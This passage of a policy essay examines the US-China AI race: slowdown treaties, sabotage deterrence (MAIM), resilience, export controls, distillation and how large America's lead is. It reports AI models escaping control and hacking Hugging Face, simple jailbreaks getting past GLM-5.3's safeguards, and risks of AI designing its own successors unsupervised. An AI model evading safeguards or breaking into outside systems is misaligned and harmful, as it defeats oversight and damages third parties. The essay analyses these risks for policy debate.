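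Governments would give up less under Plan A than under a halt. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown. That forecast is very speculative, but a deal that offered even a fraction of that growth would win support more easily than one that offered none.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S, that the planners considered. They think its main weakness is that agreements tend to break down, so governments should try to solve alignment while the agreement lasts. Millions of expert-level AI systems would do the work inside sealed data centres, in case some are untrustworthy. Scher and colleagues think this is a gamble, because an AI system weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, and one strong enough to solve it may not be safe. This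 disagreement probably matters more than any over chips or inspections, because if Scher and colleagues are right, Plan A would allow the most dangerous systems to exist years before anyone knew how to control them.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted it. The plan's timetable may also be too slow. In July his median forecast was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the agreement in the scenario begins.

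### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that made a more modest request, for tools that can slow automated model development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

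The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. They did not call for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagree among themselves. They propose no thresholds, penalties or dates.

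Their reasoning matches the payoff table. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. This is decent evidence that many people in the race would prefer mutual restraint, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular treaty, because a company gives up nothing by signing a request for tools.

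The signatories also wrote that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, part of MIRI's draft may be out of date. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much just by being run. If current models can, governments would also have to monitor what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive checks.

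### Cheating, one-sided restraint and entrenched power

Many opponents expect a rival to cheat. Advocates reply that they designed their agreements for governments that expect cheating. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials from the two countries planned together constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. A small breach might also achieve little, if advocates are right that a hidden project would need more than a decade.

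Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that better monitoring does not give governments the legal authority to enforce a deal or make them keep their promises. He is right that the plans cover finding chips in more detail than the politics of responding to a breach. Still, the most credible punishment requires no court or air strike: the United States could start racing again if China cheated. In the example above, that threat is enough to deter cheating when timely detection is more likely than not. The threat would weaken if the United States had fallen too far behind to catch up.

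Another objection is that the United States would end up binding only itself. MIRI agrees that a one-sided pause would achieve little, and its draft agreement would bind both countries and let each check the other. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow down too. This is riskier than a simultaneous deal because China could decline.

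Friedman adds that the two countries have different weaknesses. The United States has strong courts and independent experts, but its government cannot quickly direct private companies. He argues that Plan A assumes the United States will gain China's power to command industry, and that China will become as open to auditors as the United States. If he is right, the United States might be slow to carry out an agreement, and China might struggle to prove that it had complied.

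Even a deal that both countries kept would require one to give up more than the other. Alexander thinks China might accept a deal because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the United States would give up more, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty, though they consider it worth accepting to avoid extinction. The loss also seems smaller if the lead is only a few months, which by Anthropic's own account might bring little security.

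Finally, an agreement could entrench the power of the countries that write it. MIRI's council would start with two members, and countries that refuse to join would find it hard to buy AI chips. Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as observers who do not really get a vote. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more sharply that Plan A gives the United States and China a well-informed way to use brute force, whereas a real agreement would constrain them.

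Advocates answer that power would be much more concentrated without an agreement. Scher and colleagues think that on the present course, one to ten people could control the first superintelligence. They would offer member countries security and supervised access to AI, and Plan A would add a share of the wealth AI creates. These benefits might persuade many governments to sign, but would depend on the continued goodwill of Washington and Beijing.

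## The argument that neither is enough

A technological lead and an arms control agreement both deal mainly with what rival governments do on purpose. Some critics think this misses much of the danger, because technology also harms people by accident and reaches groups that no treaty covers. Richard Danzig, secretary of the US Navy under President Clinton, made an early case for this view in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). The paper covers artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and autonomous systems, and its thesis is that "superiority is not synonymous with security".

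### Accidents that nobody can deter

Danzig accepts that the American military has good reasons to want better technology than its enemies, above all deterrence. But deterrence works on people deciding whether to attack, so even a lead that discouraged every deliberate attack would not prevent accidents in the leader's own systems.

New technology also spreads. Danzig argues that rivals almost always acquire an innovation soon after its inventor does, and that many of these rivals will probably have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. The leader then has to worry about their accidents as well as its own, because a pathogen or computer virus that escapes in one country can reach others.

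Danzig also thinks nobody can reliably estimate these risks, because the new systems are complex and opaque and interact in ways their designers did not plan. He expects the American national security establishment to "lose control of what it creates" a number of times, and he sees no way to stop the risk from growing. He considers the usual safeguard of keeping a human in the loop, where a person must approve what the machine does, "of little and declining benefit".

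Danzig explained why in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A president has about 30 minutes to respond to a reported nuclear attack, but no human has seen the missiles take off. Satellites detect the launch, computer models interpret the signals, and the president gets the results. By then the machines may largely have shaped the decision. If Danzig is right, the understanding between Trump and Xi about human involvement in military AI decisions will protect people less than it seems to.

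A leading company's own models caused harm in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also got into other outside systems, after OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could at first only suspect that a leading AI company was responsible. Danzig had described the same uncertainty a year earlier, saying that a government hit by an AI cyberattack might not know whether it was a malfunction, an escape from a laboratory or a real attack.

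He recommends that the armed forces shift some of their effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. He also recommends that they design systems that fail less badly and recover quickly, because fixing a technology after a country has come to depend on it is very expensive. His example is the insecurity of today's computer networks.

Danzig's most demanding recommendation is that the United States help its opponents avoid accidents, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. He therefore sees agreements as useful, but more for preventing accidents than for protecting against enemies. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is close to what he had in mind.

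By 2025 Danzig was also urging the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. He told ChinaTalk that the first mover's advantage in cybersecurity is "significant but perishable". Whoever gets a new model first can make repairs like those that Mythos later allowed, and can also plant hidden exploits in an opponent's software as a deterrent. The repairs fit well with his earlier advice, but the exploits are harder to reconcile with it, since secret code in another country's systems could also malfunction or be mistaken for the start of an attack. Danzig also thinks it is probably good for humanity that the United States has competitors, because they limit what it can do, though he would not like them to win and worries about what each side might do out of fear of losing.

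Danzig gives good reasons not to expect a technological lead alone to make a country safe, but he does not show that the leader would be safer with less technology. If nobody can estimate the added risk of accidents, nobody can weigh it against the benefits of deterrence. A country that fell behind would also still be exposed to everyone else's mistakes.

### Giving up safety rules for speed

Some governments and companies treat safety rules as an obstacle to winning. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice". Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

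- Extra speed now produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter in the race.
- Getting there first adds more security than hasty, lightly regulated deployment takes away.

Abiri argues that a lead in AI does not last, because capabilities spread within months. Researchers publish their methods and change jobs, hackers steal secrets, and training gets cheaper every year. On one public leaderboard, the best Chinese model closed most of a nine-point gap in 13 months. A country that drops its safety rules would therefore accept lasting risks for a short advantage. This argument is persuasive unless the country can do something valuable in those months, such as repairing its software.

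He doubts that rules slow companies down as much as the companies say. China has rules too, and since 2023 its companies have had to pass security assessments before offering generative AI to the public. Clear rules can even speed an industry up. After Congress gave the US drug regulator fixed deadlines and more resources, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got permission to sell them 40% faster than through the ordinary process. But these examples mostly show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, not that it is faster than no regulation, which would spare a drug company the ten-month wait.

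Abiri's objection to the third assumption covers three periods, taken from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, he worries most about cheap forgeries and cyberattacks. He thinks the main defences against forgeries depend on law: labels that record where an image came from, duties on platforms to disclose how they promote content, and liability for companies that ignore foreseeable harm. Within a few years, AI might help small groups make biological weapons, and governments would need to test models and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Later, companies might build systems that nobody can control. In each period, deregulation would remove some protection, and adversaries would soon have the same technology anyway.

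This is the strongest part of his case, but he overstates it. In his abstract, Abiri calls all three promises false and writes that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of systems people cannot control. His evidence is more mixed. He reports that American banking rules passed after the 2008 financial crisis cost banks over $50 billion a year, and that China's security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by about six months. If a lead lasts only months, as Abiri argues, a six-month delay could use up most of it. To show that investors like regulation, he cites a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI, in which 57% of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth.

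A more careful version of the argument is that some safety rules cause little delay and prevent serious harm, so a government that abolishes all safety rules to move faster is probably making a mistake. A country could accept this and still try to stay ahead. Abiri is not optimistic about agreements either. He points out that the Bletchley Declaration, signed by governments at a 2023 British summit on AI safety, contained only one binding commitment, to meet again.

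### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues object to racing even if it speeds a country up, because the country could still be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of AI. At most one country can win, and they see no guarantee that it would be the United States. They also find little public evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, and suspect that American talk of a race could push it to start. Their most concrete example of the risk of war is Taiwan, which China claims and where the chipmaker TSMC is based. A race would give both countries one more reason to fight over it.

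They consider loss of control potentially the worst of the three. A race leaves less time to work on alignment, diverts staff and money from safety research, and encourages secrecy. The number of developers also matters, because even if most are careful, the least cautious one may decide what happens, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at human-level general AI, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

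An agreement could reduce the number of developers, at least for a while. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor than a few large data centres. They have more hope for alignment research, including research that one country does alone and then gives away. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research follows Danzig's advice about helping opponents, and it doesn't require either side to trust the other. But it works only if somebody finds a reliable method and the least cautious developers use it.

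### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a standoff in which any country that tries to build superintelligence alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, the usual term for nuclear deterrence between superpowers.

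Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would fear the project because the country that runs it could dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and would endanger everyone if it loses control of the system. Either fear gives other governments reason to stop the project, and they can do so fairly easily because data centres are hard to protect. A government that foresees this will not start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this situation and need only recognise it.

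They reject both main alternatives. A voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A crash programme to win a monopoly on superintelligence would need an enormous site that satellites could see and missiles could hit, and China would respond before it was finished.

Sabotage could escalate in steps. A government would begin with espionage and then secretly interfere with training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. A country could put its data centres underground, but hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would also take three to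 five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the MAIM standoff would need maintenance. They say each side should make clear how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They want governments to build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that rivals can tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. MAIM might therefore begin without a treaty, but it would probably need several agreements to last. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make more of its own chips and drones, which is part of the case for staying ahead.

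Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's atomic project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that sabotage is possible, but they are weak evidence that it deters. None of the three governments abandoned its programme because of the threat of sabotage alone, and North Korea built its weapons anyway. Unlike China and the United States, Nazi Germany and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

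### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation published an early reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the main objections: the threat is not credible, intelligence about a rival's progress is too poor, and there is no clear threshold for attacking.

The threat is not credible because carrying it out could lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. They add that a government might still take the risk if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

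AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the plan's inventors acknowledge. A satellite can show how big a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing or how efficient the methods are. A government with poor intelligence might miss a real superintelligence project, or bomb a data centre that was running an ordinary commercial product, such as a shopping assistant.

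The lack of a clear threshold may be the most serious problem. AI improves gradually, without a definite event like a missile launch. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence requires a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about the point when AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement. Leading companies already believe they are close to automating AI research. If progress became very fast after that, a rival that waited for proof might act too late, and one that acted sooner would have to attack work that companies now do every day.

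Like Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments have enough foresight to consider such drastic action. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in AI Frontiers, defends the plan by answering that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI design its successors without much supervision. Events since then support each side a little. Mythos alarmed both governments, but they responded by discussing a hotline rather than threatening each other's data centres.

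Even if the threat worked at first, it might become more dangerous over time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that AI may make data centres much harder to hack or infiltrate. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten with, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

### Preventive attack

A government that sabotages or bombs a rival's project because it fears being weaker later is making a preventive attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written by Burdette and Demelash for RAND, sets out the factors that create pressure to attack and applies them to AI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their conclusion as being that AI could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

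That belief may be too weak at the moment. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and note that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

Governments have faced similar choices before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, although it was far stronger than both countries. This suggests governments are reluctant to attack even when they have a large advantage, but we cannot infer from two cases how they would react to a development they thought could end their independence.

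Deterrence by sabotage can only work if leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to attack over it, but then they might also attack when nobody is trying to build it. Import AI describes a related dilemma about whether experts should teach policymakers how powerful AI could become or mostly keep quiet about it. Keeping quiet seems worse. Leaders who understood the danger of losing control would have a reason to negotiate as well as a reason to attack, while leaders who learned of it suddenly, in a crisis, would have little time to do anything but attack.

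### Resilience

If a country could survive a rival's breakthrough, it would have less need to race or attack. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think the race is dangerous because each government expects that whoever reaches human-level general AI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the Cold War, when submarines and protected missiles could ride out a first strike and still retaliate, so neither side had to fire first. They want to make the AI ecosystem resilient enough to reduce the pressure to act first in the same way, without slowing American progress.

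This fits Jervis's point that a state that can survive being cheated can wait. Better hospitals and more secure power grids also do not alarm rivals. But resilient data centres would undermine the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Governments would have to choose between protecting their AI projects and leaving them exposed to reassure their rivals.

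Resilience might also give a country an advantage. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country's long-run success depends on what it gains from AI minus what it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose a fast country gains 100 and loses 40, while a slower one gains 80 and loses 10. The slower country is better off, by 70 to 60. Jackson builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If so, it is better to prepare for accidents than to hope to prevent them all. According to the key findings RAND published with the paper, resilience matters most when AI risks are severe and spread easily between systems. If AI turns out to be fairly safe, resilience mainly protects a country's existing position.

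Resilience has limits, though. Repairing old infrastructure and stockpiling medicines takes years, but a new model can appear in months. Hendrycks and colleagues also think attackers have a strong advantage in biological terrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so a defender might have to spend much more than the attacker. Loss of control is the hardest case. A country can restore its power grid after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, or a much bigger one, as long as people can still shut the AI system down. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to keep a superintelligence under control, because people who had lost control could not go back to a safer version.

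## How long a lead in AI lasts and what slowing down costs it

In July 2026 Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese AI was only weeks behind American AI, according to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*. In December an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the gap at six to seven months. Some of the difference between these estimates may be real, but much of it comes from people measuring the lead in different ways.

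### Time, scores, chips and use

The most common measure of a lead is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the best American model reached that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It was widest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4, and it never fell below four months.

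Other analysts compare scores directly. Stanford University's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. Such figures can mislead because strong models get nearly full marks on older tests. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 98.6% on one set of maths problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that it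 is a mistake to judge models from every period on one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to its own era.

Public tests also seem to overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. In Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, he said that Chinese labs appear to tailor their models to the tests, possibly without meaning to. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private.

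A lead in computing power is a better guide to the models a country can build next. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. Converting computing power into months is imprecise. A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage gave a lead of one to two years.

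China does best, or at least tries hardest, at putting AI to use in its economy. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April that Beijing's "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says China leads in physical AI, such as robots, and the United States in software and agents. But China's six leading AI companies together bring in only about 10% as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

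China's advantages in engineers and electricity are weaker evidence. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that electricity cannot make up for missing chips. Qian also notes that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

### Estimates from 2026

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so it can place Chinese and American models on one scale. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones on cyberattack tasks. This is close to comparing Chinese models with American ones, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Barry makes the same comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using GLM-5.3, which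 Z.ai launched in August. Business Standard's *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports an estimate for that model from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

| Estimate | Model and skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
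| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| NIST, in Business Standard | GLM-5.3, cyber | about 4 |
| Barry, November | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

A lead measured in months can also understate the gap in ability if the leader has sped up. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, with a gap of 8 points on its index. It had also found that the frontier was rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. American models had probably sped up, so Chinese models could be only a few months behind and still trail by some way in ability.

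Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, shows how much the measures can differ. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) in tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". Of the 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

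A week later, government testers at UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved building an attack on the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In CFR's *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition*, Chris McGuire put Kimi K3 about six months behind on cyber.

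Fedasiuk's figure of "weeks" therefore seems to have been true of some skills at most. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A recent change to the index accounts for a little of that gap.

Most of these estimates date models from their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds about two months to the American lead, making it roughly nine. A seven-month lag also means only that China now has what the United States had seven months ago, and China could take more or less time than that to match today's American models.

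### How followers catch up

ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind the leader. Without that advantage, it estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The figure rests mainly on IFP's work. Sixteen times the computing power should give a 13-month lead, and IFP estimates that distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months. It calibrated that estimate on scarce evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly says that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

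Chinese labs might instead be close because they use their chips better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* accepts that a shortage of chips pushes labs to use them more efficiently, but notes that labs with more chips can run more experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, also help most in large training runs.

**Published ideas.** Labs learn methods from one another through research papers, blog posts and conversations, and a follower can wait for training data prices to fall. Just knowing that something works also helps a follower. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who thinks DeepSeek would be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. Nobody has measured this channel's effect separately. ChinaTalk thinks this and the other lesser channels add a little to the 6.5 months from distillation.

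**Distillation.** Developers often distil their own models legitimately to make smaller versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that Anthropic had reported three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to such campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came this way.

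Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to collect outputs for training other models. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Coding is the hardest skill to protect because programmers who use Claude have to see what it does to their files, and a Chinese lab can train on those actions without the hidden reasoning. ByteDance's founder has banned his own lab from distilling other companies' models because he thinks copying can narrow the gap with competitors but can't put a lab ahead of them.

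**Theft.** ChinaTalk counts stolen secrets and weights among the channels, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much they matter. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model would immediately eliminate the lead in models, but would still need chips to run the model and train its successor.

**Open models.** American companies keep their best models closed, so open models now mostly spread technology from China to everyone else. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes GLM-5.3 as strong at building cyberattacks, like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests. Meanwhile, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than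 10,000 flaws in critical software. For a bank or a power company, the lead was therefore useful for the few months before anyone could download a similar tool.

Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In 2023 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through overseas affiliates, and many turned to renting them abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). IFP estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Legal sales matter less because China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 chips that Washington cleared for sale, to make its companies buy domestic ones.

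### What export controls have changed

The controls have made computing power scarce for Chinese labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that this scarcity was the only thing keeping those labs from catching up, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). It is harder to show that the controls have lengthened the lag in Chinese models. In mid-2026 the lag was about as long as its average since 2023, or shorter. It might have been even shorter without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

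The new limits on rented chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, provide a better test. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

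The effect on China as a whole may be smaller. By IFP's figures, each doubling of computing power adds about three and a quarter months to a lead, since a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. At that rate, if China lost a quarter of its supply, the gap would grow by only a little over a month. Moonshot is unusually exposed, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips.

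Triolo thinks we will know in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. In AI Proem, he agrees with critics that export controls push China to develop its own technology. If they are right, the controls may lengthen the lead for a few years but shorten it later.

### Two ways of slowing down

Many people assume that if the United States slowed down, China would continue at the same speed. In that case, halving the speed of American progress would erase a seven-month lead in 14 months. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Kimi K3 came out, he argued that the country could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation. Amodei's warning against slowing by more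 than the lead rests on the same assumption about China.

ChinaTalk rejects it, because a follower that relies on the leader's work will slow when the leader does. It considers two scenarios. In the first, the government limits how much computing power American labs may use, or how far they may use AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the labs to lose a sizeable part of their lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips loses relatively little capability.

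As a rough estimate from IFP's figures, American labs would lose about 3.25 months if they gave up half their computing power. That would halve a 6.5-month lead if China still gained as much from distillation as before, and reduce it by less if Chinese labs had less to copy. Giving up three quarters of their computing power could eliminate the whole lead.

These figures come from years when people did most of the research. If AI systems can speed up their own development, a ban on automated research would mean giving up much more progress than past trends suggest, and a Chinese lab that automated its research might no longer need American models to learn from. The losses from limiting automation are therefore far more uncertain than the losses from limiting chips.

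In the other scenario, labs develop models as fast as before but hold them back longer for safety tests. Suppose China is about six months closer to the United States because it can learn from American models, and American labs delay each release by another six months. Chinese labs would then get new models to learn from roughly six months later, and the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change. ChinaTalk thinks the true gap, counting unreleased models, might even widen. That gap would have a limit, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be only 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American models to follow. Delaying releases would not prevent theft. American companies would also lose some sales, although ChinaTalk does not expect all of that money to go to Chinese labs.

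The best direct evidence that China's pace depends on America's is recent and thin. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. This supports ChinaTalk's view, but it also suggests a conflict between blocking distillation and slowing down. If the safeguards succeed, the lead should grow towards 13 months, which would give America more room to slow down. But Chinese labs would then rely less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

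Less drastic measures should reduce a lead by less. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear which country they would help. Better estimates may still not settle the political question of when to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied "the larger, the better".

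## What past technological leads did for their holders

Earlier leads in military technology give some evidence on whether a larger lead in AI would make a country safer, as people who want the largest possible lead assume. The inventor has not always gained the most. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies worked out how to win battles with it.

### How an invention becomes power

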